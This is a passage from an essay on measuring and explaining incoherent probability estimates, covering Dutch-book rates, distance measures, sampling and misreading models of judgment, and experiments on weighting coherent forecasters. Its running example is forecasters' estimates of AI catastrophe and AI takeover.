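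Dividing by the total stakes hides repetition. A bookmaker can make 28 cents for certain from the forecaster who makes the same two-point mistake on 14 topics, but needs $28 worth of tickets to do it. His rate is therefore 0.01, the same as that of the forecaster who makes the mistake once. Dividing by the largest ticket instead gives 0.28 for him and 0.02 for her. But this figure also grows with the number of estimates a person publishes, so a critic who uses it to compare two people should check similar numbers of claims for each.

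### How far the credences have to move

The philosopher Julia Staffel measures incoherence by the distance between a person's credences and the nearest coherent ones. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, lists four kinds of distance that the book considers. Three of them are easy to work out for 10% and 12%:

- *Absolute distance* adds up the changes. She has to close a gap of two points, so it is 0.02 however she divides the change between the two numbers.
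- *Chebyshev distance* is the largest single change. It is smallest if she moves both numbers to 11%, which makes it 0.01.
- *Euclidean distance* is the length of a straight line on a graph with one credence on each axis. The nearest coherent point is again 11% and 11%, about 0.014 away.

The fourth, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares probabilities by their ratios, which matters for small numbers.

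The first two distances always equal the two betting rates. Suppose the bookmaker may use any mix of tickets worth up to $1 each. If the forecaster had priced them at 11% and 11%, no mix could guarantee her a loss, because those prices are coherent. Her actual prices differ from these by one cent per ticket, so no mix can guarantee her a loss of more than two cents. By a general theorem, some set of bets always reaches this limit, so the largest sure loss always equals the smallest total change. If the limit is on the total stakes instead, the largest sure loss equals the Chebyshev distance.

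*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel 2017) connects distance from coherence with accuracy. If we measure accuracy with the Brier score, the matching distance is the sum of the squared changes, which for her is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. Moving to 11% and 11% guarantees her a gain in accuracy of the same amount, and no other pair of numbers can guarantee more. In general, the distance to the nearest coherent credences equals the largest gain in accuracy that any alternative can guarantee.

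A gain of 0.0002 is tiny compared with the other differences between forecasters' scores. If C doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.03 better on that claim than one who said 20%, a difference 150 times as large.

### When the probabilities are small

A second, more optimistic forecaster gives C 0.1% and T 1.2%. The table compares the two forecasters. Its last four rows use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which I explain below.

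| | 10% for C, 12% for T | 0.1% for C, 1.2% for T |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss divided by total stakes | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| Sure loss divided by largest stake | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Guaranteed gain, Brier score | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |
| Nearest coherent estimate of C, Brier score | 11% | 0.65% |
| Guaranteed gain, logarithmic score | 0.0010 | 0.0061 |
| Nearest coherent estimate of C, logarithmic score | 10.96% | 0.35% |

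The optimist's inconsistency is smaller by the betting measures and the Brier score, but he gives one kind of catastrophe twelve times the probability he gives catastrophe of any kind. Moving each forecaster's estimates to the nearest coherent pair by the Brier score would multiply his catastrophe estimate by 6.5 and hers by only 1.1.

The logarithmic score, which the accuracy argument also covers, reverses the ranking. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If C happens, a forecaster who said 10% gets a penalty 0.69 larger than one who said 20%, and one who said 0.1% gets a penalty 0.69 larger than one who said 0.2%. The score is therefore sensitive to ratios between small probabilities, and by this standard the optimist's conflict is about six times as large as hers. His nearest coherent estimate becomes 0.35%.

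Whether ratios or differences matter more depends on what someone will do with the estimate. The foundation described earlier values a safety programme at $1 million for each percentage point of catastrophe risk. Correcting its estimate from 10% to 11% changes its decision about programmes that cost between $10 million and $11 million, while correcting it from 0.1% to 0.65% changes its decision about those that cost between $100,000 and $650,000. If the proposals it receives are spread evenly over all prices, the first correction affects more of them, because its price range is wider ($1 million against $550,000). If most proposals cost a few hundred thousand dollars, the second correction matters far more.

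Choosing between the Brier score and the logarithmic score means choosing how much weight to give different decisions. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, builds on work by Schervish that treats each score as an average loss over many yes-or-no decisions. Each decision has a threshold, the probability at which the better option changes. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a decision with a threshold of 0.5% counts about 50 times as much as one with a threshold of 50%.

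Ratios also matter to someone who is ranking risks. A government that puts the chance of another disaster at 0.5% would rank AI below that disaster if it put the AI risk at 0.1%, and above it at 0.65%. Differences matter more to someone who is adding up expected losses, because a rise of one percentage point adds more expected loss than a rise of half a point, whatever the starting risk. A critic who reports a degree of incoherence for very small estimates should therefore also give the ratio.

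### What greater coherence guarantees

Staffel argues that people who can't be fully coherent still benefit from getting closer. Jackson explains this by distinguishing goods that are worth something only when fully achieved, such as getting a dream job, from goods where each improvement helps, such as learning a language. Staffel thinks coherence is the second kind, because credences guide action and represent the world, and they can do both better without being perfect.

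De Bona and Staffel support this by proving that if a person moves her credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, each step makes her less incoherent and more accurate whatever happens. The result holds for the Brier score and other scores that share some of its mathematical properties. If our forecaster goes only halfway, to 10.5% for C and 11.5% for T, she halves the bookmaker's sure profit and gets three quarters of the guaranteed gain in her Brier score.

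The guarantee doesn't cover every way of becoming more coherent. If she leaves C at 10% and cuts T to 10%, she becomes fully coherent, but her total score gets worse if there is a takeover (1.62 instead of 1.5844). She may have good reasons for the cut, but she can't justify it as a sure gain. De Bona and Staffel accordingly describe more accuracy and less incoherence as compatible but not equivalent goals.

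The result also compares a person's forecast only with a slightly adjusted version of it. Consider a coherent forecaster who gives 40% to both C and T. If neither happens, his total Brier score is 0.32 and hers is 0.0244, so he does about 13 times worse. If there is a takeover, he does better, with 0.72 against her 1.5844. Because her numbers are incoherent, we know that 11% for both would have beaten them, but we don't know which of the two people is closer to the truth. Whether incoherent people are less accurate on average is a question for experiments.

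The claim that a less incoherent person is always better off in some respect needs a further principle, that it is better to miss a smaller guaranteed gain in accuracy than a larger one. The same idea seems plausible for money. Suppose one person passes up an option that would certainly have paid $90 more than the one he chose, and a second person, facing different options, passes up a certain extra $1. The second seems to have chosen better, even if she ends up with less money. But someone who cares only about accuracy could reply that only people's actual accuracy matters, and that a missed guarantee is just one fact about how they reached it. Philosophers haven't settled whether the principle is true.

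### When the nearest repair is the wrong one

Konek objects that protection from sure losses is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In his main example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but gives 20% to both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 50% each. Moving towards them makes him less incoherent and is sure to improve his Brier score. But his 20% for heads was right, so the sensible correction is to raise tails to 80%.

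Konek compares going halfway in each direction. At 35% for both outcomes, or at 20% for heads and 50% for tails, a bookmaker can guarantee the same profit, $0.15 per dollar of total stakes. But given the coin's real chances, the expected Brier score is 0.545 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second, and lower is better.

The difference also affects Joshua's choices. Suppose the true chance of heads is 20%, and he can take a bet worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, or one worth −1 for heads and 6 for tails. With his original 20% for heads, he picks the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he becomes coherent by raising heads to 50%, he makes a worse decision, picking the first bet, which is worth 3.8 on average.

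Staffel can answer part of this. She says her theory is for evaluating people's credences and can't tell a particular person how to change them. Jackson regrets this, since people who fall short of the ideal could use advice. Staffel also considers measuring the distance to the nearest credences that meet all the requirements of rationality, including matching known chances. For Joshua those credences are 20% and 80%, so moving towards them would count as progress, but moving towards 50% and 50% would not.

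Konek keeps Staffel's general strategy but replaces the betting measure. He suggests judging credences by the average loss from acting on them, across the decisions a person might face. This gives scores of the same general type as the Brier score. If the accuracy score and the decision score are similar enough, some move towards coherence is sure to improve both. Konek proves this only for credences in a single claim and its negation, and he leaves open why the two scores should be similar. He also gives a pair of standard scores for which the argument fails when someone has 90% credence in a claim and 20% in its negation.

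No one knows the chance of an AI catastrophe the way Joshua knows his coin, but a forecaster may have better reasons for one number than for the other. For example, she may have based the 10% on a year of work and the 12% on none. A critic shouldn't assume that her real view is 11% just because that is the nearest coherent estimate.

### Whether the ranking depends on luck

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic accepts that more coherent people are less exposed to sure losses. But he objects to ranking people's rationality by their distance from coherence, because new evidence can reverse the ranking by luck.

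His example has two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, with opinions about a coin that may be biased. Each spreads their confidence over all possible values of the coin's chance of landing tails, from 0 to 1. The area under the resulting curve should be 1. Ben's area is π, about 3.14, while Ann's curve rises so steeply near 1 that its area is infinite, so Ben is less incoherent. They then toss the coin once, and each multiplies the height of their curve at every point by the probability that a coin with that chance of tails would give that result. Ben's area becomes about 1.57 whichever way the coin lands. Ann's is still infinite after tails, but after heads it is exactly 1, so she is now coherent and Ben isn't.

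Both handled the result the same way, so Babic thinks the toss shouldn't change our view of who is more rational. He concludes that the important question may be whether someone's credences can be rescaled to add up to 1, which has a yes-or-no answer.

The example works only if neither person rescales their curve after the toss, though a coherent person normally would when learning from evidence. Without rescaling, someone who started with a flat curve of area 1 would have an area of only a half after the toss, so the procedure makes even coherent people incoherent. Babic defends this by arguing that rescaling would erase the incoherence that the theory is supposed to compare. The example also needs an infinite area, which a list of published percentages can't have.

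The standard rule for learning from evidence applies only to people who start out coherent. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating incoherent credences*, propose a requirement for everyone else. An incoherent person should avoid any plan for responding to evidence that increases the loss a bookmaker could guarantee, which is equivalent to avoiding plans that increase her distance from coherence. This addresses how Ann and Ben should learn, but the ranking could still change if one of them became more coherent faster than the other.

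Luck can remove an inconsistency from published forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to an AI system causing a nationwide blackout by the end of 2027, and 3% to one causing any large blackout by then. If no such blackout happens, both estimates go to 0 in 2028 and the conflict disappears, even though she never noticed it. A critic judging how carefully she thinks should therefore measure the inconsistency in her original estimates.

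### Large inconsistencies that are nobody's fault

The size of an inconsistency also doesn't show how easy it was to avoid. The woman in the earlier example pays ten cents for a $1 ticket on a remote digit of π being a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, the ticket can never pay out, and her rate of incoherence is 0.1. If it is a 7, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can buy from her, for ten cents, a ticket that is certain to pay $1, and her rate is 0.9. Measured against total stakes, her sensible price is therefore either 10 or 90 times as incoherent as the 10% and 12%.

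*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using these rates to guide people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics, as an answer to Savage's question about how someone can learn just by thinking or computing. A simpler way to judge a forecaster is to calculate the sure loss only over the futures she hasn't ruled out, as Hacking's standard suggests. The ticket on π then has a rate of 0. Our forecaster's rate is 0 until the interviewer points out that a takeover is a catastrophe, and 0.01 afterwards if she keeps both numbers. By Dogramaci's stricter standard, which counts whatever she could have worked out in a simple step, her rate is 0.01 from the start.

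## How much inconsistency to expect from a careful forecaster

To judge whether a two-point conflict is large, we need to know how much a careful person's numbers vary anyway. Paul Christiano, whose estimates for takeover and mass death turned out to be consistent, said in 2023 that his numbers change from day to day, sometimes because he has considered new evidence but normally because a number expresses his beliefs imprecisely. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

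If someone's estimate of a single event can move by 33 points in a day, they can easily put two related events in the wrong order when they estimate each one separately. Psychologists have proposed two detailed explanations of how this could happen to people whose underlying beliefs are coherent.

### Counting imagined futures

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people have no direct access to their own credences. Suppose someone at a fair wonders how likely she is to knock down a coconut with one throw. She remembers earlier throws or imagines new ones, and counts the successes. Her knowledge of coconuts and of her own aim determines how often a success comes to mind, but her answer depends on the few throws she happens to think of. If she considers the question again, she will think of different throws, and her answer may change.

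Suppose our forecaster's underlying credence in catastrophe is 10%, and she estimates it by imagining 20 futures and reporting the share that end in catastrophe. The number of catastrophes will vary like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. She will say 0% about 12% of the time, 5% about 27%, 10% about 29%, 15% about 19%, and 20% or more about 13%.

Suppose a forecaster estimates a probability by imagining N independent futures and counting those in which the event happens. If the event has probability P, the standard deviation of her answers, which measures how far they typically fall from their average, is the square root of P(1 − P)/N. For a 10% event and 20 futures, that is 6.7 points. If she judges the same event twice from separate sets of 20 futures, the difference between her answers has a standard deviation of 9.5 points. With 100 futures each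 time, the two figures fall to 3 and 4.2 points. She could answer 10% after counting two futures out of 20, and 12% after counting three out of 25, and a gap of two points is unremarkable even for someone who imagines 100 futures.

Her estimate for T (a permanent AI takeover) is also higher than her estimate for C, which it shouldn't be. The table shows how often that would happen if her underlying credences were coherent and she imagined a new set of futures for each question.

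| Underlying credences | T higher than C, 20 futures each | T higher than C, 100 futures each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for C, 8% for T | 30% | 27% |
| 10% for C, 2% for T | 6% | under 1% |

When a forecaster's credences in AI catastrophe and AI takeover are only two points apart, imagining five times as many futures makes the conflicts between her estimates smaller but hardly any rarer. If she thinks most catastrophes would be takeovers, she will often contradict herself by rating a takeover as more likely than a catastrophe, however carefully she thinks about each question.

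Larger conflicts are harder to explain by sampling. The most charitable assumption about the person who gives T 60% and C 10% is that his underlying credence in both is 35%. Even then, with 20 futures for each question, a gap of 50 points in that direction would come up only about once in a thousand attempts. Sampling is also an unlikely explanation for the forecaster who puts the narrower claim above the broader one on 14 topics out of 14, even though each of his gaps is only two points. If his two credences were nearly equal on every topic, the narrower claim would come out higher at most half the time, and it would do so on all 14 topics less than once in 16,000 attempts.

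### How many futures come to mind

All these figures depend on the number of cases, which is hard to observe. In *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues propose estimating it from how much a person's answers vary when they judge the same thing repeatedly. Christiano's 33%, 50% and 66% have a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is the spread expected from someone with a credence of 50% who draws on ten cases each time. He chose those numbers to illustrate a point and wasn't reporting actual answers, so this is only a rough indication.

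The cases may not be independent either. People who list animals from memory tend to name related ones together, and someone imagining the future may likewise produce several versions of one story. If her 20 futures are variations on three stories, they give her less information than 20 independent ones would, so her answers would vary more than the formula suggests.

If the forecaster judged both claims from the same 20 futures, her estimate for takeover, T, could never exceed her estimate for catastrophe, because every takeover she counted would also count as a catastrophe. But Zhu and colleagues cite work suggesting that people carry only a summary of the cases they considered, such as a count, from one judgment to the next.

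### Why a good guesser might be incoherent on purpose

A person who pictures one throw and sees the coconut fall shouldn't conclude that it always will. Zhu and colleagues propose that people allow for this by acting as if they had already seen a few extra cases, β in which the event happened and β in which it didn't. If the event occurs in S of the N cases that come to mind, the estimate is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

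Suppose β is 1 and she pictures a single throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off. The formula gives 2/3 for hitting it, 2/3 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. Every hit either knocks the coconut off or doesn't, so the last two probabilities should add up to 2/3, but they add up to 1.

The correction generally makes each estimate more accurate, as long as the β people use is roughly right for the events they judge, but it also makes the estimates incoherent on average. Zhu and colleagues think the accuracy justifies this, since someone who imagines new cases for every question couldn't be coherent anyway. They estimated a realistic β from how often British texts use phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" and the percentages people attach to those phrases, and the best fit was 0.27. With 20 imagined futures, this would raise a credence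 of 10% to an average answer of 11%, compared with 13.6% for a β of 1.

### Misreading the cases

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, attribute the same pull towards the middle to mistakes in reading memory. They assume that a person estimates a probability by going through the cases in memory and counting those in which the event happened. For each case, there is a small probability d that she misreads it, and so counts an event that didn't happen or overlooks one that did.

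Suppose a second forecaster has an underlying credence of 5% in C and a 2% chance of misreading each case. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are catastrophes and 950 are not. On average she overlooks one of the 50 and wrongly counts 19 of the 950, so she counts 68 catastrophes, or 6.8%. Misreading raises her estimate of a rare event because there are more cases in which the event didn't happen, and so more chances to count it wrongly. In general, if P is the underlying credence and d is the chance of misreading a case, the average answer is (1 − 2d)P + d, which is above P when P is less than 50% and below P when it is more.

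Now suppose her 5% is split evenly over five pathways to catastrophe, no two of which can happen together. Each pathway accounts for 10 of the 1,000 cases. On average, she overlooks 0.2 of these and wrongly counts 19.8 others, so she counts 29.6 cases for each pathway.

| Claim | Underlying credence | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 5% | 6.8% |
| Each of the five pathways | 1% | 2.96% |
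| The five pathways added together | 5% | 14.8% |
| No catastrophe | 95% | 93.2% |

Her answers for the five pathways add up to more than twice her answer for catastrophe as a whole. With n pathways, their sum exceeds her overall answer by (n − 1)d, or 8 points here. But her answers for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" still add up to 100%, because misreading raises the first by 1.8 points and lowers the second by the same amount.

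The simplest test of coherence is to check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The second forecaster passes although her stated probability is more than a third too high, so passing doesn't show that a small probability is free of upward bias. Breaking the event into pathways exposes the bias, but a critic shouldn't conclude that the resulting 14.8% is her real view, because her answer to the single question, 6.8%, is much closer to 5%. If Costello and Watts are right, we can recover the 5% from her answers. Dividing the 8-point excess of 14.8% over 6.8% by 4 gives a d of 2%. Subtracting this from 6.8% leaves 4.8%, and dividing by 0.96 gives 5%.

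A reader of Christiano's list suggested that he publish the average of the numbers he would give on different days. Averaging would remove much of the random variation, but in Costello and Watts's account the upward push would remain. Averaging can even make conflicts more common, because rounding often produces ties and averaging breaks some of them. When Costello and Watts simulated people who round their answers to the nearest ten points, the narrower claim came out higher in 16% of single comparisons and 19% of comparisons between averages of two answers.

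The two accounts predict the same average answers when d = β/(N + 2β). For example, a d of 2% matches a β of 1 and 48 imagined futures. For claims that combine several conditions, Costello and Watts later assumed that people misread cases more often, and Zhu and colleagues assume that people imagine fewer cases. Suppose the forecaster misreads 2% of cases for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 5% for "an AI company loses control of its systems and they take over permanently". If her credences are 10% and 8%, her average answers are 11.6% and 12.2%, so the more detailed claim comes out higher even on average.

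### What the experiments found

Costello and Watts tested their account with questions about Irish weather. In one experiment, 83 people estimated the chance of "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold" on a random day, along with the same four estimates for 11 other pairs. In 49% of the comparisons, they gave "A and B" a higher number than one of its parts, which breaks a rule of probability theory. Probability theory also requires A plus B to equal "A and B" plus "A or B". If every answer has the same d, the errors on the two sides should cancel. The difference averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the answers fitted this second rule almost exactly on average.

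In a second experiment with 66 people, Costello and Watts predicted that four combinations of answers would equal d instead of 0, and that two others would equal 2d. The four averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and the two averaged 48.7 and 52.7, close to double. People with a higher d also made more "A and B" errors (a correlation of 0.57).

In the second experiment, the average of −0.01 that Costello and Watts report is less impressive than it looks, because it pools averages of −3.9 and +3.8 for two combinations that should each have averaged 0. If we treat the 594 values behind each of those two averages as independent, both are about three standard errors from 0, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The extra misreading that Costello and Watts later assumed for combined claims may account for deviations like these.

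The experiments also imply a d of about 25%. At that level, someone with a credence of 5% would give an average answer of 27.5%. The participants were students working through a long list of weather questions, so a professional forecaster should do much better. But nobody has measured how much better, so the 2% in the example above is an assumption.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two accounts using questions such as "If the weather is frosty, how likely is it to be icy as well?" Under Costello and Watts's account, certain combinations of the answers should average exactly 0. Under the sampling account, they should deviate from 0 when the two kinds of weather are closely linked. Among 59 people, seven of the eight combinations deviated in the direction Zhu and colleagues had predicted. Their model also best fitted the average answers of 40 people, while the misreading model best fitted those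 of 18 and simple counting those of one.

In another experiment, with 84 people and weather events that were less closely linked, the sampling account fitted 52 people best and misreading fitted the other 32 best. The comparison was closer when Zhu and colleagues fitted every individual answer instead of each person's averages. The sampling account fitted better if people imagine no more than 17 cases, but in the second experiment misreading fitted better once the model allowed 24 or more. Under either account, people with coherent underlying beliefs would regularly give incoherent answers.

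### Events nobody has seen

People remember cold and cloudy days, but nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. If we apply Costello and Watts's account literally, the forecaster finds no catastrophes in memory, and her average answer is d, which comes entirely from misreadings. That is a poor description of someone who has weighed arguments about AI for years. The sampling account describes her better because it allows for imagined cases. But no experiment in either paper shows that people imagine futures reaching to 2100 in proportion to a stable credence. Those futures might come to mind because they are vivid or because the forecaster has recently read about them. In that case, the formulas could describe how much her answers vary without showing whether their average is accurate.

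In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) propose a rival theory that deals directly with one-off events. They argue that people begin with a vague, non-numerical feeling of likelihood and then turn it into a number. When people judge whether two things will both happen, they often average the separate probabilities. Someone who gives 80% to AI surpassing humans by 2100 and 10% to a permanent AI takeover by then would give about 45% to both, although the most she can coherently give is 10%. Khemlani and colleagues found errors of this kind in two experiments. Costello and Watts object that averaging would make people commit the error for almost every pair of events, whereas for many pairs they rarely do. If Khemlani and colleagues are right about AI forecasts, though, the error comes from averaging, and imagining more cases wouldn't reduce it.

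We also can't assume that a particular forecaster's small probabilities are too high. They would tend to be if the forecaster's estimates leaned towards 50%. Earlier experiments support such a lean, and *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases* found a nearly symmetric pull in four of them. But when Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) asked people about dice rolls, the answers leaned towards some value below 50%. If a forecaster's answers lean towards 3%, a credence of 5% will come out too low. *Individual differences in the perception of probability* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2021) found that some people's estimates lean towards the middle and others' towards the extremes, even in a task where the average estimate was accurate.

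Both accounts also describe quick judgements, while a careful forecaster can check her answers. Costello and Watts expect such checks to be rare and to take effort. In an earlier experiment, a participant had to bet either on one event or on that event together with another. She knew that the single event was always the better bet, but said "sometimes I'm really drawn to the double one". The baselines above therefore suit a forecaster who answered two questions quickly and separately, like the one who said 12% in an interview. If she had written both estimates in one paragraph and reread it before publishing, finding them in the wrong order would be much harder to explain by sampling, even if they were only two points apart.

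## Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

Noisy guessing should make people's answers both contradict each other and miss the truth, so people whose probabilities are less consistent may be worse forecasters. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s, usually by asking questions with known answers, such as who first walked on the moon. They compare how far each person's probabilities are from coherent with how far they are from the truth.

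Inconsistency and inaccuracy needn't be closely linked, because noise is only one source of error. Suppose the best estimate of some risk from the available evidence is 10%. One forecaster has an underlying credence of 10%, imagines 20 futures, and reports the share in which the event happens. The squared distance between her answer and 10% will average 0.0045. Another forecaster has a credence of 30% and does the same with 100 futures. His answers vary less, so his contradictions will tend to be smaller, but his average squared distance from 10% is 0.042, more than nine times hers.

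Researchers have used coherence to make estimates more accurate. They can replace each person's estimates with the nearest coherent ones, or average many people's estimates and give the more coherent people more weight. If weighting improves accuracy, that suggests incoherent people know less, because the average improves only if the more coherent people were closer to the truth. An improvement from replacing the estimates doesn't show this, because the replacement may only correct people's arithmetic.

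### Repairing one person's numbers

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a made-up case about a detained man. He came from one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts read how common each of 12 features was in each tribe and which features the man had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of people in two of the tribes and 10% in the other two. If the features are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities that he belongs to each tribe are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

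Everyone belonged to exactly one tribe, so the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%. On average, they added up to 154% for half of the analysts and 177% for the other half, who had just learned a technique that intelligence agencies teach for comparing hypotheses. The analysts also estimated how likely the man was to be friendly or hostile, which depended only on his tribe. Those two probabilities added up to 98% in one half and 95% in the other. The forecaster with five pathways to catastrophe had the same pattern.

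If four estimates that should total 100% instead total about 165%, they must be about 16 points too high on average, whatever the right answers are. The analysts' average miss was 23 points, so much of their error was this excess.

If an analyst gives the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, repair changes the answers to the nearest coherent ones, which are 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The total of the squared misses falls from 0.0406 to 0.0306, and the accuracy theorems guarantee a fall of this kind. They don't guarantee that the average miss will fall, and here it stays at 8.5 points. Lowering all four answers improves the first two, which were too high, but worsens the last two, which were already too low. The typical analyst was much further over 100%, and repair cut the average miss in the whole group by 35%, from 23 points to 15.

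Mandel and colleagues also repaired sets of four random numbers. The average miss fell from 33 points to 21, or 36%, so repair improved random numbers about as much as it improved the analysts' estimates. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have missed by 13.5 points on average, slightly less than the average analyst did after repair.

Averaging the repaired answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original 23. Some of this gain didn't depend on the analysts' knowledge, because averages of random answers settle near 25% for each tribe. But as more answers were averaged, the analysts' averages also got better at ranking the tribes from least to most likely, while the random averages didn't. This shows that the analysts knew something about the tribes' relative chances.

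### Giving coherent people more weight

Mandel and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that the group did slightly worse when they gave more weight to analysts whose answers had added up to nearly 100% than when they weighted everyone equally. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) had found that adjusting forecasts to make them consistent, combined with giving more weight to the more consistent forecasters, beat a simple average by up to 30%.

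In the 2013 study, 58 psychology students rated the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For the moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. The first and third probabilities should add up to the fourth, and Karvetski and colleagues measured incoherence by the size of the gap between that sum and the fourth probability.

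The measure gave better results without the second statement, "Armstrong wasn't first." Many people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and giving 50% to both "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong wasn't first" is perfectly coherent. But if someone also gives 50% to "Aldrin was first" and 50% to "Armstrong or Aldrin was first," the chances for the two men add up to 100% instead of 50%, so the other three statements are enough to detect the guess.

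Researchers have used several rules to weight people by how incoherent their estimates are. Mandel and colleagues gave each person a weight of e^(−β × d), where d is the distance from the person's numbers to the nearest coherent ones and β is a number that the researcher chooses. When β is 0, everyone counts equally, and the larger β is, the less an incoherent person counts. The table applies this rule to estimates of C (catastrophe) and T (takeover), with weights relative to that of a coherent person.

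| Estimates | Distance from coherence | Weight if β = 1 | Weight if β = 10 | Weight if β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% for C, 11% for T | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% for C, 12% for T | 0.014 | 99% | 87% | 24% |
| 0.1% for C, 1.2% for T | 0.008 | 99% | 93% | 46% |
| 10% for C, 60% for T | 0.354 | 70% | 3% | 0% |

The same two-point conflict can reduce a forecaster's weight by 1% or by three quarters, depending on β. The optimist in the third row keeps more weight than she does because the rule uses differences rather than ratios.

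In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalyzed the 58 students' answers to measure how much weighting adds on its own. They repaired everyone's numbers first, so any further gain had to come from the weights. They then simulated groups of up to 100 people by drawing students at random, with repeats, and compared weighted averages with unweighted ones. They tried three weighting rules, each with β set to 1, 10 and 100. In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4%.

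The 21.4% figure is the best result from many combinations of rule, β and group size, so a researcher who had to choose a combination in advance should expect less. Collins and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination, but all of them drew on the same 58 people, so the results are less precise than the number of simulations suggests. These are the students from the 2013 work, so the 21.4% doesn't independently confirm the earlier 30%.

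Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by the plain distance between the probability and the truth, which favours people who claim to be certain. A student who is 70% sure that Armstrong was first expects to miss by 42 points if she says 70%, but by only 30 if she says 100%. With a large β, the weighting tended to pick out people who were both coherent and certain. They were usually right, but when one of them was wrong, the group's answer was badly wrong. The reward for certainty can't explain all the gains in accuracy, because the 2013 work also found gains using the Brier score, which gives people no reason to exaggerate.

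### Why weighting works for some questions

Thirty of the students rated one statement from every topic before returning to any topic, so related statements could be at least 60 questions apart. The other 28 rated all the statements on a topic in a row. The first group found it harder to stay coherent, but weighting by coherence worked better for them. In simulated groups of only two students, coherence weighting beat equal weighting more than 82% of the time when related statements were spread out and more than 59% when they were consecutive.

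Collins and colleagues explain this by how students manage to be coherent. A student who knows that it was Armstrong will say 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for "Armstrong or Aldrin", however far apart the statements are. She doesn't need to remember her earlier answers or know any probability theory. A student who is guessing has to remember what he said, so his numbers will probably clash when the statements are far apart. When they come in a row, he can add his first two numbers to get the third, so his coherence no longer separates him from the student who knows.

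If this is right, coherence is a better sign of knowledge when it is hard to achieve. Paul Christiano's list of estimates adds up, but he wrote the numbers side by side, which made it easy to check that they fit. Consistent answers that a forecaster gave months apart, without looking back, would be stronger evidence of knowledge.

Weighting helped even more with a puzzle from four experiments with 2,858 participants. An imaginary island has two species of turtle that look identical but differ in how often they carry certain forms of two genes. Participants learned some of the probabilities and had to work out others. Suppose 30% of the turtles belong to the first species, and 80% of these carry a certain form of a gene, compared with 20% of the second species. Then 24% of all turtles are first-species carriers and 14% are second-species carriers, for a total of 38%. A turtle with that form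 of the gene therefore has a 63% chance of belonging to the first species (24 divided by 38). This last step uses Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for working back from evidence to its possible causes.

For these questions, Collins and colleagues found that weighting reduced the average error by up to 38.0%, again in the best of many combinations. Someone who can apply Bayes' theorem gets answers that are both coherent and correct, so here coherence was a sign of that skill, not of knowing a particular fact.

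Four participants gave 50% as every answer. Their answers were coherent, so they got full weight, but they missed by about 25 points. In one version of the puzzle, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 when β was 100, because the larger groups were more likely to include one of these four. Weighting by coherence handles such people better in the tribes puzzle. An analyst who gave 50% to all four tribes would have had a total of 200%, 100 points too high, and with the β of 5 that Mandel and colleagues chose, would have had only 8% of a coherent person's weight. Whether lazy answers look coherent depends on which relationships the researcher checks.

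This may also help explain why weighting failed with the analysts. Mandel and colleagues suggest that their puzzle contained all the information needed, so repairing the estimates captured most of the benefit and there were no better-informed people to give more weight. But the turtle puzzle also supplied the information, and weighting still helped there. The two consistency checks differed in difficulty. Anyone can make four numbers add up to 100% without looking at the clues, while fitting the turtle answers together normally takes the same reasoning as getting them right.

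Both puzzles are quite different from forecasting. Collins and colleagues report that earlier researchers had also improved group forecasts of sports results, economic events and US presidential elections by giving more weight to more coherent people. They expect both explanations to apply to forecasts, since a good forecaster needs to know what drives the outcome and how to combine that knowledge.

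### Inconsistent answers and inconsistent people

These gains come from giving a student's answer about the moon landing less weight if her estimates on that topic were inconsistent. Critics often want to conclude more broadly that someone who contradicts himself on other subjects is less reliable on this one. Collins and colleagues tested this by weighting each student's answer on one topic according to the average incoherence of her answers on the other 59.

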